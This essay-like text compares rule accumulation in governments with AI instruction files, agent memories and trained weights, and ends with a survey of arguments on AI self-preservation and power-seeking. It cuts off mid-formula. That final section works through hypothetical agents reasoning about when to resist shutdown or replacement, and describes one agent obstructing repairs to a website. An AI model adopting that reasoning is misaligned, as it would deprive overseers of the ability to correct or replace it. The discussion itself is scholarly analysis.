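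An increase of 15 per cent in eight years doesn't prove that the Canadian scheme did nothing, because the number might have risen faster without it. *Regulatory Offsetting Schemes as Effective Governmental Self-Binding Device* (2026) estimates what would have happened without a scheme in Germany, which adopted one in 2015. The researchers used language models to search more than 3,000 legal acts for clauses that restrict people and for passages that repeal or replace older law. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. They found that the scheme had not reduced regulatory burdens, even though they had considered Germany one of the countries where it was least likely to fail.

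This result counts against neglect as the only explanation, since the scheme gave German ministries a reason to look for old rules, but it doesn't establish that interest groups blocked the repeals. Knill and colleagues note that in these schemes no outside body can punish a ministry that fails to comply, and that governments often leave it unclear what counts as a "rule". A ministry could therefore neglect the scheme too. They also give a political reason to doubt such schemes. People who benefit from an existing rule will fight to keep it, and a formula for counting rules doesn't weaken them.

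### Packing more into each rule

When a scheme counts rules, an agency can get round it by putting more into each rule. Suppose an agency wants to introduce 12 provisions under a two-for-one order. Issuing them as 12 separate rules would require 24 repeals, but combining them into three rules would require six.

Knill and colleagues say that American agencies used this method, known as bundling, to get around the 2017 order. They cite a study by Nou and Stiglitz, but it doesn't show this. The study counted the subjects that agencies listed for each of about 19,000 proposed rules and 41,000 final ones from 2000 to 2017. Between the first two years and the last two, the average rose from about 4.0 subjects to 4.8 for proposed rules and from 4.4 to 4.9 for final ones. The rise began long before the order, and the figure for proposed rules dipped around 2017. Nou and Stiglitz only predicted that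 the order would encourage more bundling. They added that bundling could backfire, because an agency that runs out of minor rules to give up will eventually have to give up a bundled one.

Bundling can also make rules harder to update. In 1989 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration set limits for 428 airborne substances in a single rule. A court struck down the whole rule. The agency then tried grouping the limits in new ways but failed to revise any of them.

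### What offsetting may still achieve

Renda reviewed nine countries and concluded that the main benefit of offsetting, ahead of the cost reductions, was its effect on officials. It made them more aware of what their rules cost and gave them a reason to manage the rules they already had. He warned that offsetting can't replace a full analysis of a rule's costs and benefits. In *Application of the 'One in, one out' approach* (2024), a study for the European Parliament, Eager, Nacer and Douvillé also judged the European Commission's version relevant and useful.

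The largest savings on record come from the United States. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's plan for 2026 targets 702 rules and projects savings of $1.5 trillion, compared with a record $211.8 billion the year before. These totals don't isolate the effect of the ten-for-one order, because a government so keen to deregulate would have repealed many rules without it. Steinebach and colleagues similarly found that, across countries, governments were more likely to adopt offsetting if they contained fewer left-wing parties or if their trading partners had already adopted it. Neither factor explained how strict the scheme was, which suggests that many governments cared more about announcing a scheme than about its details.

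### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the usual advantage of existing rules, because supporters must assemble a majority to keep the law, rather than opponents having to assemble one to repeal it.

The blog Splitting Infinity proposes that every law should expire after 20 years, with a compulsory vote on renewal a month before. Its main example is the Jones Act, a century-old American shipping law that the domestic shipping industry defends. Under the proposal, the industry would have to win a new vote every 20 years to keep the law. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted the constitution to come up for revision about every 19 years, because by then most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead.

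The post gives no figures on how often legislatures would renew everything, but limited time alone would lead them to do so. The US federal government has roughly 200,000 regulations, so a 20-year limit would require officials to renew or drop 10,000 a year, or 40 every working day. They would probably renew most of them in batches without reading them, so rules would survive through neglect, much as they do now. A shorter list would get more attention, but it would also give the industries concerned a fixed date to prepare for.

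When a rule has an expiry date, legislators can let it lapse or make it permanent. Congress did both with the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001. It set an expiry date for 16 of the act's provisions, made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and extended the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020.

### What AI has made easier

To remove a useless rule, a government has to find it, know what it still protects, and overcome opposition from the people who benefit from it. AI has so far helped mainly with finding such rules.

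In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that President Trump had created in January. The presentation described an AI Deregulation Decision Tool that would examine about 200,000 federal regulations, and estimated that about 100,000 of them could be eliminated. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that agencies were to finish their own lists of regulations to eliminate by September 1, a task the presentation said would take less than four weeks, and that staff would review the proposed deletions. DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

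According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development in under two weeks. But an employee there said that it had misread the law several times.

In July 2026, after the anniversary had passed, the administration still had 702 rules on its list of planned repeals. That is under 1 per cent of 100,000, but the comparison is rough because one repeal can delete many sections of the code. It is also unclear from the total how many of these rules the tool had found.

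d-fine's *Artificial Intelligence Can Help Simplify Rules and Reduce Red Tape* summarizes a feasibility study for Germany's federal finance ministry, which concluded that, under the right conditions, AI can reliably identify rules that could be simplified. The software picks out short passages, adds their legal context, and has a language model compare them. It must check whether two provisions apply to the same cases before it calls them contradictory, and give reasons that a person can verify. American states are at an earlier stage, at least for rules about AI itself. StateScoop's *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies* (2026) describes a proposal from the Aspen Policy Academy for a tool that would identify gaps in states' AI policies.

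It is harder to know what a rule still protects, because its text often doesn't include that information. A reader can't tell from the wording of the TSA's limit on liquids whether the scanners at a given airport can distinguish water from explosives. DOGE's tool looked for regulations that the law no longer required, but that didn't establish whether they were useful. An agency may have adopted a valuable safety rule that no statute ever required.

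People who intend only to simplify rules can also remove protections. The European Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker, from 2014 to 2019, presented its programme as neutral simplification. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, argues that the programme often weakened safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. A trade association would probably describe some of the same changes as removing red tape. An AI system can list everyone a rule affects, but it can't settle a dispute over whose interests should count for more.

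American law also requires an agency to explain a repeal. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former officials warn courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and it is generally impossible to see how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. So far the agencies it mentions use AI mostly to sort public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal. This saves staff time but does not prevent objectors from suing.

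AI might even reduce the pressure to repeal rules. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that fixing inefficient cybersecurity rules matters less than ever now that AI can handle compliance. If software can fill in a pointless form in two seconds, a company has little reason to keep complaining about it. The form then stays in force, and the agency can add another with almost no extra work for anyone.

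### Whether cheaper oversight could replace procedure

All these schemes try to remove existing rules. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that AI could instead remove the reason for having so many, at least among the procedures agencies must follow.

He starts from the difficulty that judges, legislators and voters have in telling whether an expert agency's decision was right. Since Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, they have increasingly required agencies to keep a record, give reasons and answer objections, as a substitute for judging the decision itself. Each requirement is defensible, but an agency has to satisfy all of them at once. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction, although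 the statute requires a "concise general statement".

If AI made it easy to check decisions themselves, agencies would need fewer of these substitutes. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on every AI system they use, recording its purpose, test results and changes, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. An AI auditor could examine every case instead of the sample that human inspectors can manage. More speculatively, researchers may learn to read an AI system's actual reasoning from its internal workings, which nobody can do with an official.

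The argument depends on how fast the cost of checking grows. In a simple form,

cost of checking = k × (complexity)^b

where k is a constant. If b is 1, decisions that are four times as complex cost four times as much to check, and overseers on a fixed budget fall behind as they always have. If b is 0.5, the cost only doubles. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, since his new files would then be one more layer of paperwork. Nobody has measured this yet. Auditors would also have to deal with AI systems that give plausible explanations unrelated to their real reasons, and with officials who approve whatever the software recommends.

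Caputo would keep some procedures even if checking took little effort. Public comment lets people take part in decisions that affect them, and it can lead an agency to reconsider. These benefits don't depend on whether a court can verify the result.

The political objection comes from Caputo's own history of how procedure survives. Organized groups learn to use each requirement, and they resist any reform that would take away their advantage. He gives the example of American tax software companies, which lobbied against simpler ways to file a return because their business depends on complexity. Similarly, a company that uses comments and lawsuits to delay a regulation wants the delay, so it won't give up the procedure even if an AI auditor shows that the regulation is sound.

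Many of these defenders work outside the agency. Replacing all its officials with software would remove Downs's conservers, but the tax software companies would still be there to defend the old rules.

Someone with enough authority can sometimes cut procedure despite such objections. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of environmental reviews, because litigants had turned a procedural law into a means of delay. The court did this without new technology or the litigants' consent.

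Caputo expects crises to create similar openings because they temporarily weaken the groups that block reform, and he thinks the present upheaval in American administrative law may be one. But he also says that reformers responded to the railways, the Great Depression and the rise of complex environmental science with new legal arrangements that each added requirements without removing the old ones.

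## Experiments on AI systems that accumulate instructions and memories

If AI systems, which have no careers to protect, also accumulate old rules and work worse because of them, officials' self-interest can't be the only cause of rigidity in ageing agencies.

A past decision can persist in an AI system in three places. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds to a text. The second is written instructions, which the system reads at the start of a task. The third is a store of records from earlier tasks, which the system searches for similar cases to use as precedents. Anyone with access can delete an instruction or a record in seconds, but training spreads a decision across the weights, so it can't be deleted that way.

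### How instruction files grow

Programmers now give much of their work to coding agents, which are language models that can read, edit and run a project's code. Many projects keep a file of instructions for these agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file might give the command for running tests, or forbid changes to a certain folder. Version control software saves every edit with its date and author, so researchers can track changes to these rules as closely as March, Schulz and Zhou tracked changes to Stanford's.

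*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files for AI coding agents from 1,925 projects. The median file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 485 words. The median edit to one of these files added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for all three coding tools studied. Of 100 edits the researchers read themselves, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones, and at most 19 removed any.

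*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which most instruction files for Cursor, another coding tool, stayed unchanged after their creation. These files didn't accumulate rules, though they could still go out of date.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 individual instructions, rather than whole files, across 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's recorded life, and the median file ended with 39. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file in a single edit.

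Files began growing again after a rewrite. In the 52 files for which Chakrabarti could compare the periods before and after, the median file lost 73 per cent of its instructions, then grew by 4.8 per cent per edit, compared with 2.8 per cent before. This growth was faster only in proportion to the file's new size. A file cut from 100 instructions to 27 would have about 39 after ten edits. The pattern resembles that of the regional water law, which expanded slowly and contracted suddenly.

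### Why old instructions stay

Chakrabarti borrowed a method from Schulz and other students of written rules, and estimated the chance that someone deletes an instruction at a given age. Wholesale rewrites did not count, since nobody judges each instruction separately in a rewrite. The chance fell steadily with age, roughly as

chance of deletion at age a = h₀ × e^(−ba)

where age is the number of edits since the instruction appeared, h₀ is the initial chance and b is the rate at which it falls.

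Suppose, using invented numbers, that each edit adds five instructions to a file and that every instruction has a 10 per cent chance of deletion at each edit. The file levels off at 50 instructions. If an instruction's chance of deletion instead starts at 10 per cent and halves every three edits, about 61 per cent of instructions are never deleted. The file then gains about three permanent instructions per edit and has over 300 after 100 edits. Chakrabarti estimated that the real chance halves about every three edits, and that without rewrites about three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted.

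His explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction. They then can't easily test whether they still need it by removing it, because another instruction may do the same job, and a failure would appear only if they removed both. To be certain, they would have to test every combination of instructions, and a file with 39 instructions has about 550 billion combinations.

Older instructions disappeared more slowly than newer ones, which suggests that people were not mainly clearing out obsolete instructions. File size did not explain the pattern either. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. This fits the idea that authors remember their reasons better, but programmers may simply dislike overruling a colleague.

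Few files contain the reasons for their instructions. Chakrabarti found a reason in only 0.9 per cent of instructions, while *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study that found one in 26 per cent, so the two must have counted differently. Files that recorded any reasons had a third fewer rewrites.

Since people write or approve many of these instructions, human habits could still explain the growth. Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment in which AI models did all the maintenance. He took tasks with hidden requirements, such as using a certain word exactly five times, and had one model write instructions for the model doing them. The first model received only partial, unreliable reports of what had gone wrong. Each round began with a fresh model, which was given the instructions but not the previous model's reasoning.

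After 51 rounds, the instructions were about three times as long as they needed to be. When the models could give the reason for each instruction in a comment that only later maintainers saw, the instructions were 1.4 per cent longer than necessary. Both versions met 44 per cent of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the instructions shorter but did not improve the results in this test. In a shorter test of 15 rounds, irrelevant comments from other tasks kept the instructions about as short as real reasons did, but the irrelevant comments did not prevent growth over the longer run.

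More capable models accumulated more instructions. Without comments, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times the necessary number, the larger Sonnet 5 with 3.1 times and Opus 5 with 6.7 times. Each figure comes from a single set of runs, and the tasks were tiny, needing about two instructions on average. The models had no careers at stake, but they faced the same difficulty as a clerk who knows a rule but not its purpose.

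Agents that write instructions for themselves show similar growth. Some save "skills", written procedures that they revise after each round of practice. In *SkillZip* (2026), these files reached about five times their original length after five rounds, as repeated rules and ever narrower exceptions built up. *Skill-V* (2026) attributes this growth to agents adding skills after failures but rarely questioning the ones they have. The TSA's screening rules grew in much the same way.

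### Whether the files help

A long file isn't necessarily harmful. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents real programming tasks with and without instruction files. They used 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no such files and 138 from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written their own. They also had the agents generate files for both sets.

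Automatically generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 per cent on the first set of tasks and 2 per cent on the second. Developers' own files raised it by 2.4 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant. The cost of running the agents rose by 20 to 23 per cent with generated files and by up to 19 per cent with developers' files.

The agents followed the instructions, which largely explains the extra cost. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task on average if the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times if it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. This resembles red tape, since each requirement added work and the results hardly changed. But longer files did no more harm than short ones. The study also measured only whether the code worked, and a team may want its agents to follow a house style as well.

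Other results are mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the files did not measurably improve correctness in three projects, but that one way of supplying the instructions reduced wasted test runs. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also cites a study in which agents with an AGENTS.md file finished faster and wrote less.

### Following many rules at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68 per cent of the words when all 500 were required.

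Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, has since repeated the test with newer models, from 2026, and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The models handled 500 words so easily that Arize had to extend the list to 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the new models, began omitting words when lists reached about 750 words.

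Rules that only require including a word are easy to follow, because one word seldom interferes with another. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 again did best of 15 models, but it followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

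The two tests measure different things. Arize counted the share of rules that a model followed, while Vasileva counted the answers that broke none. She found that failures on different rules were nearly independent. In that case, if a model follows each rule with probability p, its chance of following all n is roughly

pⁿ

A model that is 99 per cent reliable on each rule would follow all of them 90 per cent of the time with 10 rules, 45 per cent with 80, and less than 1 per cent with 500. In practice the decline was steeper, because each added rule also lowered the chance of following the others. Asking the models to plan first did not help, and letting them correct themselves or try again added only one or two to the number of rules they followed.

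In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested longer lists of 10 to 160 rules about length, wording and layout. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 per cent of its answers when given 10 rules, in 24 per cent when given 40, and in none when given 80. Four other models also fell to zero or close to zero by 80 rules, whether the rules were written as a list, a table or ordinary prose.

Models also follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test in which models had to keep to requirements throughout a 50-turn conversation. Compliance with a single requirement fell by more than 11 per cent from the first turn to the last, and compliance with several at once fell by more than 38 per cent. Replacing a requirement halfway through restored compliance to its original level, but it then declined faster.

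The models mostly failed by leaving rules out, and they took up new ones readily, which is nearly the opposite of ossification. They were more like the overloaded environmental agencies in Knill's study, although those agencies tried to neglect the least serious cases. The rules in the AI tests were not ranked by importance, so it is unclear whether a model would drop the trivial ones first.

### Agents that reuse past cases

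An agent with a memory can repeat its old decisions even if nobody has turned them into rules. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. For each new task, each agent retrieved the most similar cases from its memory and used them as examples.

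All three began with 100 to 180 stored cases and then handled between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks. The researchers compared policies for deciding which new cases to store. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| New cases stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those an AI judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
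| Those that matched the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

An agent that stored everything did worse than one that stored nothing. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right. If the agent copied a mistake, it saved the copy as another example. To confirm this, the researchers ran the driving agent again with correct answers in place of its own stored ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time, both when the agent stored every case and when an AI judge chose which cases to store.

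A bad precedent can therefore spread even when no one has an interest in defending it. Most of the experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Larger models of that period also tended to follow similar cases, but newer ones might notice more of the errors.

Deleting cases helped if the researchers could judge them accurately. When they checked results against the correct answers and deleted cases that had led to poor results, the hospital agent's accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent. When an AI judge chose what to delete, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, because the judge also deleted useful cases. Governments face the same problem when they repeal rules without knowing what the rules protect.

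A simpler policy was to delete cases that the agent seldom retrieved. This shrank the memories by at least 60 per cent and usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The policy would be risky for a system that has to remember how to handle rare emergencies.

Agents can also make too little use of their memories. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a small pilot study, the memory system supplied the correct, up-to-date fact in 55 difficult test cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Agents also seem to do worse with longer histories. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) compared week-long histories with three-month histories, in which more facts had changed. Every system tested was worse at remembering over the longer period, and 11 of 14 were worse at reasoning. An agent may therefore be misled by an old fact or fail to use a new one.

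### Rewriting the record

Since a memory can't grow forever, many agents periodically condense it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which this made an agent perform worse. The agent was learning to use everyday applications and rewrote its notes after every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads), and the agent completed 66.7 per cent of its tasks. At the next step it cut the notes to 122 tokens, and its success rate fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had achieved without any notes.

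Their remedy was to keep the notes as separate items, each with a count of how often it had helped or misled the agent. The agent proposed additions and corrections to individual items, and ordinary software merged them into the list and removed duplicates. This raised success on agent tasks by an average of 10.6 per cent over other methods. Most of the protection came from preventing the model from rewriting the whole list.

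Condensing can also damage a record gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it draw general lessons from them, updating the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the puzzles. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions in a single step, it still solved every puzzle.

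The solutions were the same in both cases, so repeated rewriting must have caused the damage. The researchers found that the model grouped puzzles that only looked alike, and that it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A lesson such as "fill the enclosed area" might be right for one family of puzzles, but without its conditions the model would apply it to others. Merton's officials made a similar mistake with the residence rule, though they had the full text in front of them.

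The researchers then let four newer models manage their own memories over 400 steps, revising and deleting them freely. All four improved at first and then declined, so greater capability did not prevent the decline. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and ended at 48, so it still gained from its memory overall.

Keeping the original cases avoided much of this loss. Agents that could choose what to do with the cases mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. But the original cases take up ever more space, so an agent eventually has to discard some or search a very large archive. An organization with good archives also has to choose between a long record and a summary that leaves out the reasons.

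### Loss of plasticity in trained weights

Rigidity can also develop in a network's weights. A network loses plasticity when long training makes it worse at learning anything new, even if it still performs well on tasks it has already learned. Dohare and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained networks on long series of tasks and found that standard methods gradually stopped working, until the networks learned no better than much simpler ones. They prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. This resembles steady staff turnover, which Downs expected to keep a bureau flexible.

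Those networks were not language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models of the same general design as GPT on one language after another, then tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. This ability declined at every size tested, from 5 million to 314 million adjustable numbers. Larger models could train for longer before the decline, but a model ten times as large would last less than ten times as long. The ability also declined when the mix of languages stayed the same, which suggests that long training alone can cause the decline.

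This is the closest of the three processes to ageing in the ordinary sense, since the network itself changes and no written rule is involved. It matters less for today's AI products, because companies usually stop changing a model's weights after release and later train a successor. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than commercial ones. A system that had to keep learning in the same weights for decades would be much more exposed to this problem, unless a remedy like the one from 2024 worked at that scale.

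### The companies' own rulebooks

AI companies also write general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec grew from about ten pages in its first version, in May 2024, to about sixty by February 2025. Anthropic's first published constitution for its Claude models, in 2023, was a list of short principles, some adapted from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version is many times longer, at roughly 23,000 words.

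The two documents grew in different ways. The Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. It sets out whose instructions take priority, includes some limits that users can't change, and illustrates its rules with many sample conversations. Many of its provisions, though, are defaults that developers or users can alter. Anthropic's newer constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions but otherwise relies mainly on judgment rather than strict rules. According to the constitution, rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but they can't anticipate every situation and may do harm if a model follows them where they no longer serve their purpose.

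Length is therefore a poor measure of how tightly these documents bind a model, as it is for European laws with long explanatory openings. Most of the constitution consists of reasons. If Chakrabarti's results for short lists of instructions also hold for such a document, the reasons should help later editors tell which provisions they can drop. But people at the two companies write and revise these documents, so the growth reflects their choices and is not evidence that an AI system left to itself would expand its own instructions.

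### Short histories and replaceable systems

All these records are much shorter than those of government agencies. AGENTS.md became a common format only in August 2025, according to Gloaguen and colleagues. The longest histories in *From Recall to Forgetting* cover three months, while the Stanford study covered nearly a century. A file that triples in its first year may level off in its fifth, but nobody has been able to observe one for that long.

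Models also change too quickly to age in one job. When Arize repeated the word test in May 2026, the three models still available from the original study were all due for retirement in June. A new model may inherit its predecessor's instruction files and memories, much as an agency that replaced its entire staff every year could keep its rulebook. But the new model has different weights and may handle the same rules much better.

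People outside the system also limited the accumulation. Programmers could rewrite an instruction file whenever it became a nuisance, and researchers could clear an agent's memory between tests, both without needing the system's permission.

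## Self-preservation in AI systems

An AI system would be harder to correct if it had a reason to stop people from changing its instructions or clearing its memory. Some researchers argue that almost any capable system would have such a reason, whatever job its makers gave it.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to survive

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm unless its designers take care. Suppose a library has an AI agent keep its catalogue accurate for ten years. If the library switches the agent off in the second year, nobody corrects the errors of the next eight. The errors also remain if somebody changes the agent's goal to selling advertising. With more computing power, the agent could check more entries. It therefore has a reason to keep running, keep its goal and gain resources,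 even if it has no fear of being switched off. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He first proposed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. He then proposed that certain instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to other goals, would serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence.

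Self-preservation of this kind has limits. In an invented example, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running. Its owners want to replace it with an equally capable successor, but the agent is only 80 per cent sure that the successor will have the same goal. Replacement would cut the chance of success to 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8), so the agent has a reason to resist. If the successor had a 98 per cent chance of finishing the task and the agent were 95 per cent sure of its goal, the chance of success would rise to 93 per cent, and the agent should welcome replacement.

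Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies similar reasoning to copies. If many copies of a system are running, losing one matters less, but each copy will usually still want to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

### A theorem about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of this argument mathematically. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward. The researchers asked what optimal policies would do under most assignments of a given set of rewards to the states.

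Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a corridor with 99 rooms, in any of which the robot can stay for good. Shutdown and each of the rooms all have different rewards. If the robot maximises its long-run average reward, it should choose shutdown only when shutdown has a higher reward than all 99 rooms. This is true for 1 per cent of the possible ways of assigning the rewards, so in the other 99 per cent the robot should stay in operation.

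Turner and colleagues also defined a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from there across many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can choose among n permanent resting places, its power over the long run is

n / (n + 1)

Shutdown leaves the agent only one state to stay in, so its power is 0.5, while the corridor's is 0.99. The proof also covers more complicated environments, including ones where actions have random results. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding immediate death would be best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

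The result for shutdown requires that the agent behave optimally and know which state it is in. Shutdown must be permanent, and there must be other lasting states that the agent could reach only by avoiding it. The agent must also look far ahead, because a robot that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with the corridor and choose shutdown in half of the assignments.

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents that value the future almost as much as the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They had not proved this, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents.

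### Objections and replies

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that Bostrom moved too quickly from what would help an agent to what it would do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even an agent that sought some power might not want to take it from all of humanity.

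He also argues that the theorem depends on how the modeller represents the shutdown state. Suppose the robot's first door leads to "Dreamland", a closed network of 1,000 harmless states in which the robot counts sheep. By the same counting, most reward assignments favour going through that door and never coming back. If this is right, developers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated robot would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, counting states is also a poor way to predict how it would respond to shutdown.

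His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can learn little about what it will do from how it would act if someone shuffled those values. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They presented the result as what to expect without other information, and acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They added that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

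The Dreamland example is a stronger objection to the theorem than to Omohundro's argument. The library's agent has no reason to count sheep, because the catalogue would still be full of errors. Its reason to stay in operation comes from its task and doesn't depend on the number of other states.

Other philosophers accept part of the thesis. Dmitri Gallow considered a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose basic desires are unknown. He found that a rational Sia would be somewhat biased towards keeping its options open and its present desires intact, but he thought this gave at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals,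 but thought the claim might be of little use for prediction, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. For example, whether a laboratory gives an agent more power than a bank account may depend on the agent's goals.

Most of these objections concern the disempowerment of humanity. A comparison with ageing bureaus requires only that an AI system would have some reason to resist shutdown or changes to its goals. Thorstad himself says it would not be surprising if artificial agents tried to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. How strongly a particular system would act on that reason depends on its other values, which researchers have to find out by testing it.

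### How this differs from a bureau

In Downs's theory, officials care more about their bureau's survival as their years of service and pensions build up. The library's agent has a reason to survive from its first day, which comes entirely from its assigned goal.

The two kinds of self-preservation should therefore lead to different behaviour in two situations. Once the job is done or someone better can do it, the agent would have no further reason to keep running, but the officials would still have their pensions to protect. When survival requires a new purpose, Downs expected old bureaus to take on new functions, whereas an agent that cared only about the catalogue would gain nothing by surviving as an advertising system. The agent might still accept a smaller change to its goals to avoid a greater loss. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a criminal AI system might agree to add respect for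 the law to its goals if the alternative were confinement.

An agent's reason to survive could still grow with age if it learned things on the job that a successor would have to learn again. If a new agent needed two years to reach the same standard, the library would get poorer work for two years after replacing the old one. Copying the old agent's records to the new one would prevent much of that decline, though an experienced official's knowledge is harder to copy.

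### How a means can become an end

Merton described officials who came to value rules for their own sake after their organization trained them to follow the rules strictly. Something similar has happened in simple AI systems. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

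Training could also teach an AI system to keep itself in operation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments in which an automatic scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. An agent that stopped halfway because someone asked it to would get no credit. If this happened often in training, the agent might learn to avoid interruptions in general, including ones that would not harm its task.

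Thorstad doubts that capable systems would make mistakes as crude as collecting useless keys. A language model has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge and can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can explain the right choice and still act differently, so its answers are weaker evidence than its conduct.

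Written instructions can have the same effect without any change to the model. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to keep a website online no matter what during a product launch, and doesn't record why. A year later, another programmer tries to take the site down for repairs. The agent still has the instruction and may try to prevent the repairs. Chakrabarti found that people rarely record the reasons for instructions, which makes this kind of mistake more likely.

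### How traits spread during training

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned a reward. This can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

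change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(w·Δs)

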